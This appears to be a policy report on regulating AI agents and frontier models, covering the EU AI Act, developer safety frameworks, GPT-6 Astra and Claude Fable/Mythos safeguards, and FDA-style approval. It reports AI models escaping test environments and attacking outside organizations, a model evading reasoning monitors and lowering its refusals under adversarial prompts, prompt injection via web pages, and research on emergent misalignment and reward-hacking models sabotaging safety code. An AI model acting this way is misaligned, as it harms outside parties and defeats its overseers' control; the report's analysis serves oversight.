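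*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act makes three assumptions that don't suit agents: that a system has clear boundaries when deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

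The losses were trivial, and the experiment is weak evidence about current models. But the same system performed very differently when the people around it changed, which no test of the model alone would have shown. This supports keeping a layer of duties on uses, and shows how hard it is to complete testing before sale.

The 2026 amendment avoids the need to list purposes. It bans systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator can break this ban even if its provider never intended such use, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible without major technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

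The EU could use the same test for some other functions. A provider of a general agent would then have to prevent it from rejecting job applicants or accept the duties that apply to hiring, regardless of what the provider writes in its documents. The test is easier to apply to abusive images, which nearly everyone agrees a provider should block, than to résumé ranking, which is legal and often useful.

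### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents caused harm before anyone had put them to commercial use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations.

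The AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. According to people familiar with the matter, it might open formal proceedings that month or in January, and it could eventually fine each company up to 3% of yearly sales.

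The high-risk duties don't cover these incidents, because they don't apply yet and neither company was selling a system for a listed use. Only the duties on models with systemic risk could apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether they cover a model that escapes from a test.

The companies have two good arguments that they don't. First, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Second, its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. The first exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system, not for a test that reaches the real world by accident.

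The Commission can rely on other parts of the text. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* shows that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before release, as soon as a developer knows that its model will pass 10^25 operations. This early notice would be strange if the law covered nothing else that happens before release.

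Pistillo (2025) examined this problem before the incidents, in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum written for the safety organization Apollo Research. It sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models that a developer uses only internally, then tests those readings against the research exceptions.

Much depends on whether and when the models involved reached the market. If a model was already on the market, the exclusion for pre-market research shouldn't protect its developer. If the developer released it later, the Commission could argue that the risk assessment should have covered the tests. A model that never reached the market is the hardest case, because it may not count as a general-purpose model under the Act's definition. The Commission also asked whether the breaches affected organizations based in the EU, which could matter because the Act concerns systemic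 risks "at Union level".

If the research exclusion does apply, it gives developers a perverse incentive to keep a dangerous model in the laboratory, where it can still reach other people's computers. California's SB 53 is clearer on this point, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. That duty applies whatever the model is for and whether or not it is on sale.

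## Can one model have different tiers for different capabilities?

Leading AI developers already give one model a separate rating for each kind of severe danger. OpenAI, for example, rates its models for biology, cyber attack and AI research, and a model can reach a higher level in one than in the others. Separate ratings work fairly well for deciding who may use which function, but not for protecting a model against theft, because a thief gets all of the model's abilities at once. They can also miss dangers that arise only when functions combine.

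### How three developers rate their models

The ratings come from safety frameworks, in which developers list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. The frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unfairly rejecting job applicants, in any number, doesn't raise an assistant's rating.

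OpenAI tracks three domains and has two capability thresholds in each, High and Critical. These are the High thresholds and what they trigger:

| Domain | What a High model can do | Protection against theft | Other required safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat | Yes | Against misuse, before outside release |
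| Cyber attack | Attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws | Yes | Against misuse, for outside release; against the model's own misbehavior, for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Yes | None listed |

Theft protection covers the whole model and applies in every row. The misuse safeguards apply to particular kinds of request, and OpenAI doesn't list any for self-improvement, presumably because it isn't worried about customers using the model for ordinary AI research.

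A Critical model poses a new kind of threat. In AI research, for example, it could make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, and sustain that pace for months. At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic began with something closer to a single tier. Its first policy, from 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped applying the levels to models and used them only for sets of safeguards, so it could match safeguards to specific capabilities. In March 2025 it added that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

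The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Main response | What the response covers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters, with exemptions for trusted users; security against theft | Filters cover one function; security covers the whole model |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | The same protections for more kinds of request | As above |
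| Being able to carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings | Published reports on the systems' abilities, behavior and monitoring | The whole model and how people use it |
| Automating the work of large, top research teams | Much stronger security, logs of all important AI development, alignment tests | The whole model and the company's own work |

Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when a model crosses a threshold. Its policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to do the latter alone. The table also has no row for cyberattacks, although Anthropic heavily restricts cyber functions in its products. A developer's list of thresholds therefore doesn't fully describe its safeguards.

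It is also not always clear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The levels cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment. The company runs early-warning tests in each domain. A model that reaches a critical level may need stronger security for its weights, which applies to all its capabilities, and limits on deployment, which can apply to only some of them. The company starts to apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind,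 2025). In April 2026 it also added "tracked" levels in some domains.

A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. The criticism applies to some extent to all three companies, which write their own thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them.

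### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to meet the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk. It names four risks that signatories must always assess, and the companies' frameworks only partly match them:

| Risk in the Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tracks biology and chemistry; still researching nuclear and radiological risks | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Critical level |
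| Cyber attack | Tracked | No threshold | Critical level |
| Loss of control | Tracks self-improvement; still researching autonomy and related abilities | Thresholds for sabotage and automated research | Critical levels for AI research and misalignment |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | No threshold | Critical level, added in September 2025 |

A company may manage a risk that its framework leaves out. OpenAI addresses persuasion through its rules on model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where regulators require more than its policy covers.

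The Code also asks signatories to define tiers for each risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. So under the EU's guidance, one model can be in a high tier for cyber attack and a low tier for manipulation. The Code doesn't combine these tiers into a grade for the whole model.

### Why theft protection can't be divided

A company can block a customer from using a model's biology function while letting the same customer draft letters, because every request passes through the company's servers. Someone who steals the model's weights, which are its trained parameters stored as files, can run the model without those servers. The company can't protect the biology function from theft more carefully than the rest, because it isn't stored in a separate file.

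If each domain calls for its own level of theft protection, the model needs the strictest of those levels, much as the "high water mark" rule gives a US federal computer system the highest of its individual security ratings. Access limits can still be set separately for each domain.

Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft of models that could help with known weapons. For models that could help develop new weapons, it suggests roughly level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research institute, which means defending against well-resourced attackers. A model past both thresholds needs the stronger protection, even if nearly all of its users only want help with emails.

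But how much protection a model needs against theft depends on the capability that would do the most harm if stolen, which isn't always the highest-rated one. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard didn't need to cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that its first biological threshold involved many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a failure of the safeguards than from theft. Its AI research threshold at the time mainly involved a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

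### GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through this process in 2026. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cyber attack. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks from unknown flaws it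 found in both.

The rating triggered some safeguards for the whole model and others for cyber requests or particular users:

| Safeguard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model | Whole model |
| Alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use | Whole model |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, inside or outside OpenAI | Everything it does with tools |
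| Training to refuse harmful cyber requests | Cyber function |
| A stricter refusal boundary for accounts that look risky | Particular users |
| Advanced cyber work only for testers at first, then through a program called Daybreak Blue | Cyber function and approved users |

The safeguards for the whole model affect people who have no interest in cyber attacks. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review an action before Astra continues, while a task that a developer runs through the API stops. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored for the company's internal system.

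The narrower safeguards are imperfect too. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its refusals on cyber attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary requests are less adversarial, and OpenAI has other layers of defense, but a failure rate of 8.5% is too high to rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the reasoning that the monitors read. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall, so a less effective monitor may have fewer violations to catch.

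It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. Its 2025 framework calls for a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. After its models breached Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, then continued smaller runs under stricter controls and kept its largest run on hold until August 28. This was consistent with the framework if the stricter controls counted as adequate, but OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

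### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organizations have to apply for Mythos.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Same | Same |
| Who can use it | The general public and developers | Vetted security teams and life scientists |
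| Risky cyber requests | Usually go to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 | Mythos handles more of them itself |
| Risky biology requests | Usually go to a less capable model, Opus 5 | Mythos handles more of them itself |
| Price per million input tokens | $8 | $8 |
| Default storage of conversations for safety monitoring | 30 days | 30 days |

The fallback models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, make a false alarm less disruptive, because a biology student whose harmless question looks suspicious still gets an answer from a weaker model. But the storage period applies whatever the customer is doing, so a law firm that only uses Fable to edit contracts also has its conversations stored, unless it qualifies for an exception.

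The two products perform about equally outside the restricted domains. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. It attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered, so the gap would probably be much larger for a virologist.

Anthropic has separate verification programs for security teams and life scientists, so it can judge applicants by the dangers of their field. In 2024 it planned to consider both how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work would be. Companies can also use some of the restricted model's cyber ability without passing this vetting, through Claude Security, a product built on that model and available to all Anthropic's enterprise customers. A narrow product like this lets customers benefit from a dangerous ability without giving them unrestricted use of it.

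Filters struggle with biology because so much legitimate work looks like dangerous work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring some work in virology and toxicology.

False alarms are hard to avoid because real attackers are rare. Suppose people send an assistant a million biology questions a day, and 100 come from people planning harm. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 2% of the others would block 99 dangerous questions and about 20,000 harmless ones. If the company cut false alarms by 85% without missing any more dangerous questions, the filter would still block about 3,000 harmless questions a day.

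Function-specific safeguards can also fail, and the consequences may then reach every function. Earlier in 2026, someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic's customers temporarily lost access to the whole model, even for tasks such as writing letters. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter stops the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is reassuring about one known technique, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop others.

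### Narrow training with broad effects

Filters and access limits don't change the model itself. A developer could instead try to separate functions inside the model, by training it to behave differently in one domain or by keeping hazardous knowledge out of it. Research on both approaches suggests that these separations are unreliable.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as praising AI rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

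A model trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had requested it to teach a security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. Examples of an assistant secretly harming its users seem to have taught the model something general about what kind of assistant it was.

The effect has also appeared in newer models. Betley and colleagues found it was more common in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and the 2026 *Nature* version of their work reports rates as high as 50%. But it may be fairly easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples could restore normal behavior.

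Safety training can fix a model's behavior in one setting but not in another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It then misbehaved more widely, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable in that setting.

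These experiments used deliberately bad training data or unusually permissive conditions, and all the models are old. They strengthen the case for retesting functions that nobody meant to change, though they don't show that a routine coding update will corrupt an assistant's health answers. They also give a reason to use controls outside the model. For example, passing a suspicious request to Opus 5 can't change how Fable writes poetry, because it doesn't alter Fable's parameters.

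### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

If a model never learned how to make biological weapons, the developer could worry less about theft as well as misuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents about dangerous biology removed. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a small language model to check them. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

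The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology than unfiltered models and did about as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after the main training. This is a considerable advantage for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't rely on filters on its own servers.

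Filtering the training data did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied from outside, such as by a search tool. A model could therefore be in a low tier for biology on its own but need a higher one once a company connects it to such a tool. The models tested were also tiny by current standards, at 6.9 billion parameters, and a frontier model might work out some of the information its developer filtered out.

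Anthropic researchers reported a smaller effect in August 2025. When they filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of that knowledge fell by a third, with little effect on its other abilities. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models, filters and tests, but filtering clearly doesn't always remove all the target knowledge.

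Separating cyber attack from programming would be harder still. Someone fixing a security flaw has to find it first, as does an attacker. OpenAI's early tests of Astra found large advances in both programming and cybersecurity. Removing everything relevant to attacks from the training data would probably produce a poor programming assistant. The problem is milder in medicine, where some of what doctors need to know about infections is also useful to an attacker.

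### Risks from combined functions

Even accurate ratings for each function can miss a danger that comes from using two together. Suppose one assistant can read a company's private files but can't publish anything, and another can post on public websites but has no access to private information. An assistant with both functions could publish the files by mistake or because someone tricked it.

Two functions together can have a higher tier than either has alone. The riskiest-use rule also misses this if it takes the maximum only over single functions. Testing every combination isn't practical. Five functions make 10 pairs, but 40 make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

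OpenAI's 2025 framework identifies one dangerous combination of capabilities. A model with strong cyber abilities that can also act on its own for long periods might get past the company's restrictions and monitoring, which would undermine its safeguards against every other risk. OpenAI tracked cyber ability but classed long-range autonomy as a research area because it judged that the threat was not yet understood well enough to measure.

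Anthropic's sabotage threshold deals with combinations more directly. It depends on how much people rely on an AI system, what sensitive assets the system can access, and whether it can pursue goals and conceal what it is doing. The policy calls such thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one clearly involves both. The same model could therefore cross it when helping to train its successor inside Anthropic but not when helping a customer plan a holiday.

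The setting matters for agents because the web pages and emails they read may contain instructions that someone planted there. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for the previous model. If that rate held for every attempt, an attacker could still expect about two of 1,000 attempts to work. The harm from those two would depend on the agent's other functions. An agent that can only summarize the page might write a bad summary, while one that can also make payments might send money to a stranger.

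A developer can create new combinations without training a new model. On September 29, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. The model's ability to find software flaws was presumably much the same as before, but it now had more opportunities to act without anyone watching. A safety assessment for such a product needs to consider the model's rating in each domain, as well as which tools the product can use, which accounts it can reach and how long it runs between human checks.

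Providers can reduce these risks by limiting permissions, which is often easier than changing the model. An agent that has to read private files could draft a public post for a person to publish. If it also needs to search the web, the provider could run the search in a separate process that has no access to the files.

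## Which lessons from combination products hold for frontier models?

Regulators could adapt many of the FDA's procedures for combination products to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The primary mode of action is harder to adapt because it depends on features these models lack.

| Feature | Combination product | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A drug, device or biologic that reviewers can examine separately | One set of weights performs every function |
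| Purpose | A stated therapeutic effect | Open-ended use |
| Change over time | Fairly stable once on sale | New versions every few months, and new tools in between |
| Evidence | Laboratory tests and, for many products, clinical trials | Capability tests and attempts to make the model misbehave |

The maker of a drug-eluting stent can test the metal's strength and the drug's release separately, and the FDA's manufacturing rules apply to each part. A developer can't separate a model's coding from its health answers, because training in one area can change behavior in another. The components around the model are closer to the constituent parts of a combination product. A hiring tool may combine a model with a résumé database, a filter and a program that sends emails, and a regulator could set requirements for each. But most of the dangerous abilities are in the model, so these requirements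 would help more with hiring errors than with cyberattacks.

A stated purpose lets the FDA weigh a product's harms against its benefits. A cancer drug with severe side effects may still be worth taking because the patient who suffers them may also recover. A frontier model, however, may benefit one person and harm another. If attackers use it to shut down a hospital, the patients don't benefit from the time it saves a programmer.

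Stability matters because it lets a regulator pool evidence. Thousands of patients with the same implant can report the same fault. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that pooling is harder for AI, because companies throughout the supply chain can modify a model and change its risks, and it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. Even an unmodified model can become part of a riskier product. OpenAI added always-on agents to GPT-6 Astra's system card less than four weeks after releasing the model, so a designation decision that took the FDA's full 60 days could have been out of date by the time it was issued.

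The contrast in evidence is smaller than the table suggests, because many medical devices reach the market without clinical trials. *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of them to prospective trials, and only 3 to studies of deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. The competency tests that the FDA is considering for generative AI devices would also be rather like capability tests, judging by *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (PYMNTS, 2026).

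How much a capability test reveals depends on the danger being tested. A cyber test can closely resemble real misuse, since the unreported browser flaws that Astra found would have been just as useful to an attacker. But nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone complete a biological attack, so developers have to infer this from partial tasks and expert judgment. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a model may behave better during tests than in use.

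### The debate over an FDA for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a company can't sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on safety experiments. The paper proposes such a scheme for frontier AI and cites the FDA and the US aviation regulator as successful examples.

Supporters think requiring approval gives companies a stronger incentive to comply than fines do. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says drug makers have good reason to follow the rules because they can't enter the market otherwise, whereas a rich technology company can budget for fines. The institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* collects statements from both sides. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. Adam Thierer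 and Neil Chilson opposed an "FDA for Algorithms".

Carpenter and Ezell count a 2023 report by Stein and Dunlop, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, among the proposals for FDA-style licensing. They also cite it when they suggest that regulators might need to approve the activities of deployers as well as developers. That would cover the hiring-software vendor from the earlier example, although vendors often lack the information and staff to test a model thoroughly.

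*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style system for AI in October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton wants companies to convince a regulator that a product is safe before they release it, and he said that drug makers do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA.

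The principle transfers to frontier models more easily than the cost of testing does. A drug maker can recover its costs over years of patent-protected sales, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. If every version needed a billion dollars of testing, developers would probably save up improvements and release them in larger steps, which could make each release riskier.

Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval is the best approach, even for medicines. They explain that the FDA's testing rules have force because the agency can refuse approval. A drug company also expects to need approval for future products, so it has reason to test more than it otherwise would and to keep the agency's trust.

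But the FDA can identify the product and the company, knows that trials are taking place, and has a good idea of what could go wrong. Many drugs can damage the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure this. No measures of catastrophic AI risks are as well established.

Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to stress tests for financial institutions. Before the 2008 crisis, such tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator that approved models based on red teaming could similarly miss a danger that no tester had imagined.

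Enforcement is the other main obstacle. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing like that scrutiny. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their tests once a product is on sale. Five years after it approved new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for them.

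Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for frontier models. The 1906 US drug law only let the government inspect and remove products already on sale. Congress added a requirement for review before sale in the 1930s and for proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators could likewise learn which tests work for AI by starting with lighter rules, such as reporting duties. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that society may not recover from the worst outcomes in time to learn from them.

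Some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections have weakened since 2024. EU and California law now identify many of the relevant models by training compute, and the largest developers publish safety frameworks. Another objection has become stronger. They observed that an unreleased model can't be ignored as easily as a failed drug, which can sit on a shelf without much danger. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems during tests. Approval required only before sale could miss such incidents, so an approval scheme for frontier AI would need to cover some development too.

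### Pre-release testing in the United States

The US government has moved toward testing models before release without requiring approval. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

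The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing it after industry pushback.

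The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) doubts that the review is voluntary. It points to the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline until the company negotiated their return, and calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but argues that the FDA at least has an established process and must tie its decisions to specific risks. In Anthropic's case, nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

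One episode is limited evidence about a new process, and the government may have had security reasons that it couldn't publish. But the White House also had no plans to publish its framework for reviewing models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies outside the White House briefing might therefore have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this.

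In September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

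In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI), and a slower pace at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside the company. But Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that a federal law may become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

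### Five procedures an AI regulator could borrow

A regulator could borrow some of the FDA's procedures without requiring approval for every model. The middle column of this table lists existing AI practices and published views. The right column lists inferences from the FDA's record, not proposals from the sources.

| FDA procedure | Existing AI practice or published view | Inference |
|---|---|---|
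| Early designation request | Developers can ask the government whether a model is "covered" (Executive Order 14409) | Let companies also ask which regulators and duties apply to a planned function |
| Published precedents | The Cato Institute criticizes the lack of public reasons and appeals | Publish a summary of each decision, with an expiry date |
| Lead regulator that consults others | The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials (Executive Order 14409) | Give consulted agencies deadlines, money and access to the same records |
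| Fallback to the most significant safety question | The federal review concentrates on cyber attack (Executive Order 14409) | Use this test first, and repeat it when the model or its tools change |
| Joint incident reporting | A US advisory committee called for an adverse-event system for AI (Carpenter and Ezell) | Make developers and product builders alert each other and share one report |

### Early requests and published precedents

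A broader designation request would let a company that plans to launch a health feature or a hiring agent learn its duties before building the product. But the FDA's experience suggests that many requests would be incomplete, and that some companies would leave out evidence pointing to stricter duties. An early answer might also rest on guesses about how the product works, as it did for Prevor's skin wash.

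The regulator could make each answer lapse if tests later revealed a stronger capability than the company had described, or if the company gave the system a new tool. An AI regulator should also be careful about copying the FDA's rule that the company's own recommendation stands when the agency misses its deadline. That rule is tolerable when the only issue is which FDA center leads the review, but it would be reckless if the company had recommended weaker protection against theft.

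Published precedents would let a second company see how the regulator treated the first. The regulator has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass and attackers could learn useful methods, but that doesn't justify hiding the outcome. A short public notice could describe in general terms what the model could do, which threshold it crossed and why that mattered.

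But publication doesn't guarantee consistency, so companies also need a way to challenge decisions, as Prevor did in court. Executive Order 14409 creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so an appeal would need another legal basis.

AI precedents would also go out of date faster than medical ones. In 2024, a regulator might reasonably have decided that a coding assistant needed no special cyber safeguards, but that decision would be a poor guide to an agent built on Astra. An expiry date would stop a company from relying on the old decision just because the product's description hadn't changed.

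### A lead regulator that must consult others

For a general assistant, one regulator could lead on the shared model and consult the health and employment regulators about particular functions. The NSA's director already consults other officials under Executive Order 14409, but the order doesn't name the FDA or any employment regulator among them. Leaving them out makes sense for a cyber review, but it would be a serious gap if the same process were used to decide whether an assistant was safe enough for health advice or hiring.

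This arrangement could easily repeat the FDA's late consultations. A reviewer assigned on day 17, the end of the FDA's recommended window, would have 13 days left in a 30-day review. The lead regulator would do better to arrange contacts and access to records before a model comes up for review, and to pay for the other agencies' time. Those agencies should also keep their own enforcement powers, so that the lead regulator can't end an inquiry by ignoring their advice.

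### The most significant safety question

The FDA asks which safety question matters most only as a last resort. General assistants usually have no primary function, so an AI regulator would need to ask this much more often and should probably start with it. If cyber attack is the most serious danger, an agency with cyber expertise should lead, even if most people use the assistant for writing. An employment regulator would still check the assistant's hiring function for discrimination.

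However, precedent can lock in an early judgment, as with the FDA's second contact lens. If an AI regulator followed precedent, an agency that first reviewed a model for cyber attack risk might stay in charge after the model became dangerous in biology. The regulator should repeat the comparison of dangers when a model crosses a new capability threshold or gains access to important tools. It should also record the second most serious danger and name an agency to watch it, since rankings of rare disasters are partly guesswork.

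### Joint incident reporting

Shared incident reports seem the easiest procedure to transfer, because nobody has to decide in advance what a system is for. If a hospital's assistant gives a made-up drug dose, the hospital might blame the company that built the assistant, and that company might blame the model. An AI version of the FDA's five-day rule, under which companies alert each other to deaths and serious injuries, would warn the model's developer before the same fault appeared in another product. One report could also go to every regulator involved if it met the strictest applicable deadline.

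Companies may delay reporting because they don't know which component failed. The FDA doesn't accept this excuse, and an AI regulator shouldn't either. Poorly standardized reports would also be a problem. Judging from medicine's decades of experience with adverse-event reports, Carpenter and Ezell expect a common framework for AI to take considerable time and investment. A short form could at least record the model version, the instructions and tools used with it, and what happened. Companies would need to remove patients' names and other private details before sharing the form.

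### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Crum argue that multifunctional AI is a poor fit for prescriptive rules, which specify how a company must design or use its product. A regulator would have to foresee the important uses and know which designs make each one safe. But users keep finding new uses, and small changes to a model's data or training can affect its behavior in unexpected ways.

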